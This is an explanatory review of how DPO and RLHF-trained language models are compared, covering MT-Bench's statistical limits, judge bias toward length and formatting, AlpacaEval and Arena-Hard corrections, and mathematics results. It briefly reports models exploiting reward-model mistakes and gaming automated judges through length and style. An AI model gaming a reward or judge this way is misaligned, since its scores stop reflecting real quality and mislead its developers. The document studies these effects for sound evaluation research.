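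Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to answers that nobody compared, whose probabilities the DPO loss does not determine. In DPO, the implicit reward and the policy are the same network, so a mistake in the reward is also a mistake in the policy. The study did not include RLHF runs, so it can't show which method over-optimises sooner.

It does give a reason not to rely too heavily on ranking accuracy. Among models of the same size, those whose implicit rewards ranked pairs more accurately did not write noticeably better summaries, as in Tang and colleagues' offline runs. A difference of a few points in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the quality of a DPO model's own answers, although it may matter more when a reward model has to label new answers.

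### Which versions of the models to compare

If quality peaks and then falls, a comparison of final models depends partly on when each team stopped training. A DPO model that peaked a quarter of the way through its data may finish well below its best, while a reinforcement learning model that is still improving finishes at its best. Using the same $\beta$ for both methods doesn't solve this, because one model can still move much further from its starting point than another. In the 2024 experiments, the smallest Pythia model moved much further than the larger ones.

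Comparing whole curves of quality against KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues did for online and offline IPO, is fairer than comparing one model from each method. In He and colleagues' experiments, DPO declined at larger divergences while GRPO did not, so the size of the gap between them, and perhaps its direction, would depend on which two models were compared. He and colleagues also plotted online DPO against the RLHF algorithms, with the same reward model scoring the answers for all of them, and the curves were almost indistinguishable.

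KL divergence is still an imperfect measure of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that choosing the best of many answers improved the gold score with far less divergence than PPO needed. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of only about 5.9. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting quality, so Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

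People who use a model also don't care how far training has moved it from its starting point. To find out which method can give them better answers, researchers would need to choose the best model trained with each method on one set of prompts, then compare those models on another set.

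## What an MT-Bench score can and cannot show

Choosing the best model from each method helps only if the final test can measure the difference between them. The final test for the first DPO chat models was often MT-Bench, which has just 80 questions. Several published differences between DPO and RLHF scores on MT-Bench are smaller than a tenth of a point.

### How MT-Bench works

For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, role play, extracting information, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a follow-up. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In another, it has to find the value of a cubic function at 2, then find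 where the function equals zero.

GPT-4 writes a short explanation for each answer, then marks it from 1 to 10. Its prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as things to consider. The MT-Bench score is the average of 160 marks, one for each turn.

To check the marks against human opinion, the team collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on pairs of answers from six models. The models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA 13B, which had no chat training. GPT-4 judged the same answers both by comparing them directly and by marking each one separately, as MT-Bench does. The table shows how often two judges agreed on first-turn answers.

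| Judges | Ties left out | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's separate marks and a person | 85% | 60% |
| GPT-4's direct comparisons and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Two random judges | 50% | 33% |

MT-Bench owes its reputation to the 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people, but that figure covers only comparisons in which neither judge called a tie. When GPT-4 marks each answer separately, this excludes 42% of the comparisons. The figure also doesn't mean that GPT-4 is a better judge than a person. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, while a judge who picks A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues therefore also measured how often a person agreed with the majority of human votes, which was 90% with ties left out. They treat this as the upper limit on GPT-4's agreement with people.

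Agreement also rose with the difference between the models, from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A DPO model and an RLHF model trained from the same starting point on the same data are likely to be similar, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

### Why DPO developers adopted it

In June 2023, a month after the DPO paper, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) added MT-Bench scores to a public ranking of chatbots. They appeared next to ratings based on 42,000 Chatbot Arena votes and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

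MMLU was a poor measure of preference training. Zheng and colleagues noted that such tests could not effectively distinguish chat models from the base models they were built on, although people strongly preferred the chat models. Chatbot Arena did measure preferences, but it needed thousands of votes per model. MT-Bench gave a small team an estimate of human preference for about $10, without recruiting anybody. Zephyr and Tülu 2 both reported MT-Bench scores that autumn, so later DPO projects could compare their own scores with these.

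### The smallest gap that 80 questions can detect

A different set of 80 questions would have given every model a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to measure that uncertainty. When two models answer the same questions, a researcher should take the difference between their marks on each question and see how much those differences vary. If their standard deviation is $s$ and there are $n$ questions, the standard error of the average gap is

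$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side.

If we assume a standard deviation $s$ of 1.5 marks, which is not a published measurement, the standard error over 80 questions is 0.17 and the interval is about ±0.33. The interval would be ±0.22 if $s$ were 1 and ±0.44 if it were 2. Scores for a single category are much less precise because each rests on ten questions, so the interval is about ±1 mark at the assumed standard deviation.

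The calculation uses 80 questions rather than 160 turns because a model that misunderstands the first turn will often do badly on the second too. Miller recommends treating related items as a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering tripled the standard error.

The same reasoning shows how many questions a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs

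$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a gap of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1.5 would take about 1,760 questions, 22 times as many as MT-Bench has. With 80 questions, the true gap would have to be about 0.47 to be detectable.

If the true gap between two models were 0.1, MT-Bench would give a statistically significant result only about 9% of the time. The worse model would get the higher score about 28% of the time. Even a significant result would be misleading, because the measured gap would have to be at least 0.33, more than three times the real one. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes this exaggeration as a general problem with small samples in language research.

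Having each model answer every question several times reduces the variance of its score, but only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, where answers are either right or wrong and the questions vary evenly in difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Even unlimited answers would cut it by only two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions.

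Win rates have the same problem. For a win rate near 50%, the interval is about ±11 points on 80 prompts and ±3.5 points on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) gives standard errors of about 1.7 points for its models on AlpacaEval 2, which is a similar interval of about ±3.3 points.

### Published gaps between DPO and RLHF

*HelpSteer2* (2024) reports MT-Bench scores for DPO and PPO models that started from the same supervised version of Llama 3 70B. The supervised version scored 7.96, the DPO model 8.04, the iterative DPO model 8.09 and the PPO model 8.13. These scores span 0.17, about one standard error, so they cannot rank the methods or even show that preference training helped. Changing the supervised fine-tuning data made a much bigger difference. A supervised version trained only on an older public dataset scored 6.75.

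The follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and added two more chat tests. "Scaled DPO" gives more weight to pairs in which people strongly preferred one response.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7 |
| Standard DPO | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8 |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9 |
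| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8% | 58.6 |
| RLOO | 8.98 | 57.6% | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.74 | 57.5% | 79.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.81 | 52.4% | 79.2 |

PPO's lead over standard DPO on MT-Bench is 0.08, far too small to be statistically significant. RLOO's lead is 0.32, just inside the ±0.33 interval. It would be significant if the true standard deviation were nearer to 1 than to 1.5, which is possible when most marks are high.

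RLOO clearly beat standard DPO on the other two tests, by 17 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 32 on Arena-Hard. Some of that advantage may not come from the algorithm, because RLOO's answers were almost 50% longer than DPO's and its reward model was also trained on people's ratings of individual answers, which the DPO runs did not use. Still, a researcher who saw only the MT-Bench scores could easily have concluded that the methods were about equal.

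DPO's improvement is also uncertain. Standard DPO scored 0.44 points higher than the starting model on MT-Bench but slightly lower than that model on Arena-Hard, possibly because both HelpSteer projects used MT-Bench to help choose which saved version of each model to report. In the first project, the team tested PPO after every four of its 64 updates, which gave PPO 16 chances of a lucky score.

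Zephyr's lead of 0.48 over Llama 2 Chat in 2023 is outside the interval, so it probably reflects a real difference between those two models. But even a more precise test could not separate the effect of DPO from the models' other differences.

These intervals also exclude the variation between training runs, which He and colleagues found to be greatest for PPO. An MT-Bench gap between one DPO run and one PPO run could come from the random seeds alone. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating error bars, notes that researchers still mostly publish test scores without them, and that the same model's score can change between two tests by more than the reported gap between two models.

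### How seldom MT-Bench separates models

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), who created Arena-Hard, measured MT-Bench's precision without assuming a standard deviation in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They took 20 leading models from Chatbot Arena, which make 190 pairs. They resampled each test's results 100 times to get a 95% interval for every model, then counted the pairs whose intervals did not overlap.

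| Test | Prompts per model | Pairs separated | Rank correlation with human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 160 | 22.6% | 0.90 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 800 | 83.2% | 0.92 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 87.4% | 0.93 |

MT-Bench separated about 43 of the 190 pairs, and Arena-Hard separated 166. Requiring intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing the gap between two models directly, so MT-Bench would separate somewhat more pairs under Miller's method. Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard and had an interest in making it look good. But they applied the same rule to all three tests, and AlpacaEval 2, which other researchers built, also separated far more pairs than MT-Bench.

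This weakness was easy to miss because MT-Bench ranked the 20 models in nearly the same order as human voters did, with a rank correlation almost as high as those of the other two tests. A test can rank a varied group roughly correctly and still be unreliable at comparing models of similar quality, as comparisons of DPO with RLHF usually require.

*SimPO* (2024), which introduces a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, compares several new training methods and finds that MT-Bench separates them poorly. It attributes this to the small number of questions and to scoring each answer on its own, and warns that minor differences in score may be random.

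Another cause is that strong models already score near the maximum. GPT-4 averaged 8.99 out of 10 when Zheng and colleagues published the test. In the *HelpSteer2-Preference* results, scaled DPO and GPT-4o both scored 8.74 on MT-Bench, but GPT-4o was 16 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and 26 ahead on Arena-Hard. If both models already get 9 for a simple request, there is almost no room for a better answer to score higher. Adding harder questions would help distinguish strong models more than adding easy ones.

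Replacing GPT-4 with people would not necessarily solve this. *Compare without Despair* (2024) describes an experiment in which three people rated each set of paired outputs from two models. When the models' outputs were hard to tell apart, most sets of ratings were inconsistent and depended on which pair the raters happened to see.

### Wrong marks and changing judges

GPT-4 was also unreliable at grading mathematics. Zheng and colleagues gave it pairs of answers to ten questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. One question asked for the total cost of a customer's books, which was $280. GPT-4 got this right when it solved the problem alone, but as a judge it endorsed an answer of $295 and made an arithmetic mistake that gave the same total.

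Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before judging reduced the failures to six. Showing it a reference answer reduced them to three, and the team adopted this approach for such questions. But GPT-4 wrote the reference answers itself, and if one is wrong, a correct answer can lose marks for differing from it. The human voters could also see a reference solution to some mathematics and reasoning questions, so high agreement between them and GPT-4 does not necessarily rule out a mistake.

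Later judges were also unreliable on difficult answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, using Arena-Hard's judging prompt, picked the better answer in only about 57% of hard pairs. A stronger judge should reduce such errors, but scores from different judges are not comparable.

Zheng and colleagues warned that scores for single answers would probably shift more than direct comparisons if the judge changed. The original GPT-4 gave itself 8.99. *HelpSteer2*, which replaced a June 2023 version of GPT-4 with the newer GPT-4 Turbo as judge, listed that June 2023 version at 8.12. The two scores may be for different versions of GPT-4, so the change of judge may not explain the whole drop of 0.87. But the drop is several times larger than most of the gaps between DPO and RLHF. Comparing a DPO score from 2023 with an RLHF score from 2024 is therefore very little help in judging the two methods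 unless the same judge marked both.

### What the questions leave out

Developers use preference training partly to make models safer and more honest, but MT-Bench barely tests safety or honesty. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their work "largely neglects safety". None of the eight categories covers harmful requests, and the judge's prompt does not mention refusing them. A model that helped with anything a user asked could get full marks. Zephyr, for example, beat Llama 2 Chat on MT-Bench despite being far more likely to produce toxic text.

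In the published MT-Bench examples, the user uses the second turn to ask the model to rewrite its answer, solve the next part of a problem or explain an idea more simply. The user doesn't test the model's honesty by insisting that a correct answer is wrong, so the examples reveal little about whether a model gives in to a mistaken user or flatters someone who wants praise. Because each conversation has only two turns, MT-Bench also can't show whether a model stays reliable during a long task, where an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

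MT-Bench combines several aspects of helpfulness, including accuracy, relevance and creativity, into a single score, so one method could make a model more accurate and less creative without changing its average. Models with large differences in knowledge can also get similar scores. LLaMA 13B scored 47.0 on MMLU and LLaMA 7B scored 35.2, but on MT-Bench the larger model scored slightly lower, at 2.61 against 2.74.

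### Where MT-Bench is still useful

MT-Bench is still useful for detecting large differences. GPT-4's verdicts matched human votes almost perfectly when two models were far apart in quality, and a team can check quickly, for a few dollars, whether a training run has worked or has badly damaged a model. The benchmark can detect differences like the 1.2 points between the two supervised datasets in *HelpSteer2*. It also tests follow-up questions, which Arena-Hard does not.

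MT-Bench remained in use in 2025. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that RLOO raised Llama 3.3 70B Instruct from 8.29 to 9.24 on MT-Bench and from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena-Hard. The MT-Bench gain is large enough to be convincing even with 80 questions. The project did not train a DPO model for comparison, because an earlier study had found RLOO substantially better. *R3* (2025), which is about reward models, used MT-Bench to evaluate small Llama models after DPO training. Its scores are not directly comparable with the others because it used a different judge, GPT-4.1-mini.

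MT-Bench has also influenced how other researchers use language models as judges. *TrustJudge* (2025) reuses the MT-Bench prompt for comparing two answers almost word for word, and *FairJudge* (2026) cites MT-Bench as an established way to evaluate models. However, the more recent studies that compared DPO and RLHF directly, by Lanchantin and colleagues and by He and colleagues, used larger chat tests, including AlpacaEval 2.

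## Length, style and judge bias in larger chat benchmarks

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, ten times as many as MT-Bench, and Arena-Hard has six times as many as MT-Bench. The extra prompts reduce sampling error, but they don't remove consistent judge bias, such as a preference for longer answers. DPO and RLHF can change the length and style of a model's answers by different amounts, so this bias could affect which method appears better.

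### AlpacaEval 2 and its length correction

The prompts in AlpacaEval 2 represent the requests people made to a public demonstration of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote, and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

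AlpacaEval's original developers did not correct for length, because people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. But once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, model developers could exploit this preference. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that changing the prompt was enough to do so. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

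Their correction estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model if both answers had been the same length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{judge prefers the model}) = \sigma\Big(a + b\,\tanh\big(\tfrac{\Delta}{s}\big) + c\,d_x\Big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $d_x$ measures how difficult prompt $x$ is for the baseline. For each model, the regression estimates its general quality $a$, the effect of length $b$, and how its results vary with difficulty, $c$. The tanh function levels off, so an enormous difference in length has little more effect than a large one. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set $\Delta$ to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all prompts.

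Suppose a model is no better than the baseline but writes answers one standard deviation longer, and $b$ is 0.6. If we ignore difficulty, the judge would prefer its answers 61% of the time, and the correction would bring that back to 50%.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was instructed to be detailed or concise. AlpacaEval's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07, so the increase could be due to chance.

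The models that lost the most places on the leaderboard were open models with preference training. One was a Mistral model trained with DPO that chose the best of 16 answers to each prompt. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters, and the correction lowered its win rate from 34.9% to 30.0%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, which put it level with the DPO model.

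A corrected win rate is a prediction about answers that the model did not write, whereas users get its actual answers. A longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more useful information. The correction can also be exploited. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. The basic correction raised this to 25.9% because it treated the poor results as an effect of length. A safeguard in the final version reduced the figure to 12.2%.

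### Arena-Hard and the effect of formatting

To find hard prompts for Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, longer conversations and non-English prompts, then sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. They kept prompts with at least six of these qualities, dropped topics whose prompts had few of them on average, and took two prompts from each of 250 topics. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, more than half of the final prompts involve coding.

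The judge writes its own solution before comparing the model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. It compares each pair in both orders, which should largely cancel out a preference for whichever answer comes first but does not cancel out a preference for one style of answer.

To measure the effect of style, Li and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct different instructions about how to write. They scored its answers with and without "style control", which adjusts for length, headings, bold text and lists in much the same way as AlpacaEval's correction.

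| Instruction to the model | Ordinary score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use more formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Avoid formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |

Asking for detail raised the ordinary score by nine points, and asking for plain text lowered it by seven. With style control, neither instruction made much difference, but the heavily formatted answers scored seven points below the model's normal ones. The adjustment may have gone too far, or the extra formatting may have made the answers worse.

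Researchers have even obtained high scores on automated chat tests with answers that had no relevant content.

### How DPO and PPO change answer length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions, the Stack Exchange data uses readers' votes on technical answers, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences. The table shows the average length of the models' answers in tokens.

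| Preference data | Before preference training | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 164 | 230 |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 248 | 257 |
| RLCD | 59 | 68 | 94 |

Both methods made answers longer, and PPO lengthened them more on every dataset. The team did not match the two methods' KL divergence or compare the quality of their answers, so PPO may have lengthened answers more simply because it moved further from the starting model.

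To study PPO in more detail, they grouped answers by length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. After this adjustment, only 2% of PPO's total reward gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The rest of the gain came from writing longer answers.

The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. A group of language models compared outputs from each version with those of the starting model. The version trained on length alone won 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD, while ordinary PPO won 58%, 58% and 63%.

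Length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half as long as ordinary PPO's. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer answers, averaging 141 tokens, but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty stopped the length-only model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive. A win over the starting model is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned much about what people want.

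The preference data was only mildly biased towards length. People chose the longer WebGPT answer 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt correlated with length at 0.72. Balancing the Stack Exchange data removed most of the correlation between score and length on that dataset. PPO then produced shorter answers than the starting model did, and these beat ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. Balancing the RLCD data made results worse.

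DPO can learn the same bias directly from the pairs. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the DPO loss itself is also sensitive to length. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so the same average change per token has twice the effect in an answer twice as long. The paper's modified loss shortened answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance. Dubois and colleagues cite *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) as another attempt to remove length's influence on DPO's implicit reward.

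### Three benchmarks, one 70-billion-parameter model

DPO does not always make answers longer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, all three versions of DPO shortened the answers of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, while PPO and RLOO lengthened them. The table shows the change from the starting model, whose answers averaged 1,729 characters.

| Training | Answer length | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
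|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | −13% | +0.44 | +2.3 | −2.9 |
| Margin DPO | −13% | +0.36 | +3.0 | −3.1 |
| Scaled DPO | −12% | +0.52 | +2.9 | −2.8 |
| PPO | +7% | +0.52 | +5.7 | +2.9 |
| RLOO | +27% | +0.76 | +19.5 | +29.3 |

Margin DPO, like scaled DPO, takes account of how strongly people preferred one answer.

RLOO ranked first and PPO second on all three benchmarks, though PPO tied with scaled DPO on MT-Bench. On Arena-Hard, DPO trailed by amounts close to the margin of error.

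Longer answers probably explain only part of RLOO's lead. Its gain on AlpacaEval 2 remained large after the length correction. Its Arena-Hard score was not corrected for length, but when Li and colleagues asked the same starting model for more detail, its score rose by only nine points, less than a third of RLOO's gain. RLOO could still have learned other habits that appeal to the judge. Its scores on tests with right answers changed much less, rising from 82.2 to 82.4 on MMLU and from 80.5 to 83.5 on HumanEval, and falling from 91.6 to 90.9 on GSM8K.

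The methods received different amounts of tuning and compute. The team tried six combinations of learning rate and KL penalty for DPO and eight for RLOO. For PPO, which was more sensitive to its settings, it searched a grid of 75 combinations that also varied the batch size. Training took 16 node-hours for DPO, 50 for PPO and 64 for RLOO.

The effect of a change in training data also showed up on the two larger benchmarks, but barely on MT-Bench. When the team trained DPO on pairs derived from older ratings of individual answers, instead of direct comparisons, its score fell by 0.05 on MT-Bench, 7.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.1 on Arena-Hard. The drop on AlpacaEval 2 was more than twice PPO's lead over standard DPO.

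In the earlier *HelpSteer2* project, where the methods' scores were closer, each benchmark had a different winner. DPO did best on Arena-Hard, PPO on AlpacaEval 2, and SteerLM, which trains a model to write answers with specified ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, on MT-Bench. A team that reported only one of these benchmarks could have recommended any of the three methods, depending on which benchmark it chose.

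Benchmarks are more likely to rank models in the same order when the differences between them are large. *HelpSteer3-Preference* applied RLOO to one model three times, with a different reward model each time. MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and WildBench, a test based on difficult requests from real users, all ranked the three results in the same order. Arena-Hard scores ranged from 69.8 to 87.0, although the algorithm was the same each time.

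### When the judge's family also supplied the training labels

Many DPO models were trained on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback and then tested on benchmarks that GPT-4 judged. *HelpSteer2-Preference* contains indirect evidence that this overlap matters. It compares the team's own reward model, trained on human verdicts, with one from the developer Skywork, whose training data included verdicts from GPT-4. The comparison uses pairs in which both answers are fairly good.

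Skywork's model was ahead by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points when people had decided which answer was better, and by 10.8 to 19.2 points when GPT-4 had. The team inferred that the model had learned to predict GPT-4's preferences in particular, but did not check this by retraining it without the GPT-4 data.

This bias would favour a DPO model trained on GPT-4 labels over an RLHF model trained on human labels, as in the comparison of Zephyr with Llama 2 Chat. If both methods use the same GPT-4 labels, both should benefit. RLHF might benefit more, because its reward model can apply GPT-4's preferences to thousands of new answers.

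Judges may also favour models from their own company. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did, and Anthropic's lower. Combining its verdicts with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced the bias and raised the correlation with human rankings from 0.93 to 0.97.

Dubois and colleagues found that changing the judge can change models' scores without changing their ranking. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large all ranked the same five models in the same order. But Mistral Large's win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude and 45.5% when it judged itself.

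### What an 80.9% win rate means

By 2026, even small models could easily beat AlpacaEval 2's baseline. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback prompts, using a Skywork reward model to score its answers. Their method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), is a form of reinforcement learning, not of DPO. It limits each update according to how much probability has moved, whereas PPO's clipping depends on the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities.

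| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4% | 69.4% | 3,147 |
| After GRPO | 77.1% | 72.2% | 1,756 |
| After DPPO | 80.9% | 79.9% | 2,003 |

The team reported the 80.9% as a record on the benchmark's community leaderboard. GPT-4o had scored 57.5% in 2024, so the small Qwen model was already ahead of it before this training. The 80.9% means that if the answers were equally long, GPT-4 Turbo, a judge from 2023, would be expected to prefer the Qwen model's answers to its own about four times in five on fairly simple English requests. That does not make the Qwen model a better assistant than GPT-4o.

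Reinforcement learning made the answers shorter here, which accounts for much of GRPO's length-corrected gain. GRPO's answers became 44% shorter without losing their appeal to the judge, so its corrected win rate rose by almost 18 points while its uncorrected rate rose by less than three. This is a real improvement for people who want concise answers, but the 18 points do not measure better content alone. DPPO also raised the uncorrected rate by more than ten points.

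Qi and colleagues reported the DPPO model from step 150 of training. By step 450, its average reward had risen from 51 to 70, but its AlpacaEval score had fallen. They interpreted this as the model exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Using AlpacaEval to choose which version to report may have made the 80.9% slightly too high. If the reward model had been trained on GPT-4's verdicts, like the larger Skywork model in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, it would have shared some of the judge's preferences.

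Like reinforcement learning, online DPO can achieve high scores. In the study by Lanchantin and colleagues, it scored 83.1% with GPT-4 as the judge, but only 60.1% with GPT-4o. On Arena-Hard, the same change of judge reversed the order of online DPO and GRPO, though both stayed well ahead of offline DPO.

### Human votes

Automated tests are meant to predict what people prefer, while Chatbot Arena collects people's preferences directly. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The prompts keep changing, which makes them hard to train for, but a team could not collect enough votes to test every version of a model it trains.

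People are also influenced by presentation. Dubois and colleagues treat Chatbot Arena as only a "silver standard", because visitors may notice surface features more easily than factual mistakes. If people and GPT-4 Turbo both like long, well-formatted answers, a high correlation between their rankings does not show that either ranking reflects accuracy. For this reason, Chatbot Arena's organisers publish a version of their ranking with style control. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, human votes separated 85.8% of model pairs, slightly fewer than Arena-Hard, the most precise automated test.

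Paid annotators with detailed guidelines may do better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* usually had three to five people compare each pair of answers and explain their choices. Only 5.9% of the explanations mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour, though people don't always know what influenced them. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, which may reflect reading order or a difference between the models that wrote the answers. Agreement on the direction and strength of preferences was only moderate until the team removed outlying verdicts and the pairs that caused most disagreement. This filtering makes the training data cleaner, but removing close calls from a test would hide the cases where two similar models are hardest to tell apart.

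Researchers can reduce the effect of length by comparing answers of similar length, as Guo and colleagues did with human ratings of summaries from online and offline DPO. This does not correct for selective reporting on public leaderboards. A developer who privately tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest rating will, on average, report a rating about 1.5 standard errors too high.

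## Whether the ranking changes with the quality measured

A single chat score can hide differences between the two methods on individual qualities. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, for example, models trained with PPO were better at coding, while those trained with DPO were usually more truthful.

### Mathematics

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, and either method can use that check to train a model. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) did this in their Online-DPO-R1 project, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics base model. For iterative DPO, the latest model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the best and worst under a rule-based check became a training pair. The PPO model was also trained on rule-based rewards.

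| Training | Problems used | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | MATH only | 26.7% | 72.2% | 57.5% | 26.8% | 37.2% | 44.1% |
| PPO | MATH only | 33.3% | 77.2% | 67.5% | 33.8% | 40.7% | 50.5% |
| Iterative DPO | With NuminaMath | 26.7% | 76.8% | 62.5% | 30.9% | 37.9% | 47.0% |
| PPO | With NuminaMath | 43.3% | 79.4% | 62.5% | 33.1% | 40.7% | 51.8% |
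| Fine-tuning, then iterative DPO | With NuminaMath | 30.0% | 84.4% | 62.5% | 33.5% | 48.4% | 51.8% |

With NuminaMath, PPO led iterative DPO by 4.8 points on average, but most of that lead came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. PPO solved 13 of them and DPO solved 8. Without AIME, PPO's lead shrinks to 1.9 points. The runs on MATH alone are better evidence for PPO, because it led on all five tests, by 6.4 points on average.

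RLHFlow describes the same results differently in two places. On the page for its model *Qwen2.5 7B DPO*, it calls iterative DPO comparable to PPO, but in its README it concludes that PPO did better unless DPO started from a fine-tuned model. DPO raised that fine-tuned model's average score from 44.4% to 51.8%, the same as PPO's. RLHFlow lists no PPO run from the fine-tuned model, so the tie doesn't show that the methods are equally good from the same starting point.

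Small gaps in these results also call for some caution. The base model's MATH500 score is 52.4% on the model page but 65.4% in the README, presumably because the test settings differed.

Two months later, several of the same researchers ran a more careful comparison in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025). They dropped AIME because its results were too noisy, and averaged the scores of 16 answers to each problem in the remaining tests. They started from the same base model and tuned each algorithm's batch sizes and learning rate.

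| Training | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.3% | 11.0% | 18.6% | 23.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 76.0% | 31.2% | 39.3% | 48.8% |
| RAFT | 77.4% | 40.8% | 38.6% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 79.0% | 39.3% | 39.1% | 52.5% |
| RAFT++ | 80.2% | 44.9% | 43.3% | 56.1% |
| GRPO | 81.3% | 45.5% | 42.2% | 56.3% |

GRPO beat iterative DPO by 7.5 points. PPO was about halfway between them, so switching from PPO to GRPO, both reinforcement learning algorithms, made about as much difference as switching from DPO to PPO. Most of PPO's lead over DPO came from Minerva Math, and the two were level on OlympiadBench.

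RAFT, a simple form of rejection sampling, fine-tunes the model only on its own correct solutions. RAFT++ adds PPO's clipping and a correction for slightly out-of-date answers. It nearly matched GRPO without learning from wrong solutions, so the contrast between good and bad answers, which is central to DPO, wasn't needed for a high score. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but its answers quickly became less varied and GRPO eventually overtook it, so the contrast may still help in longer training.

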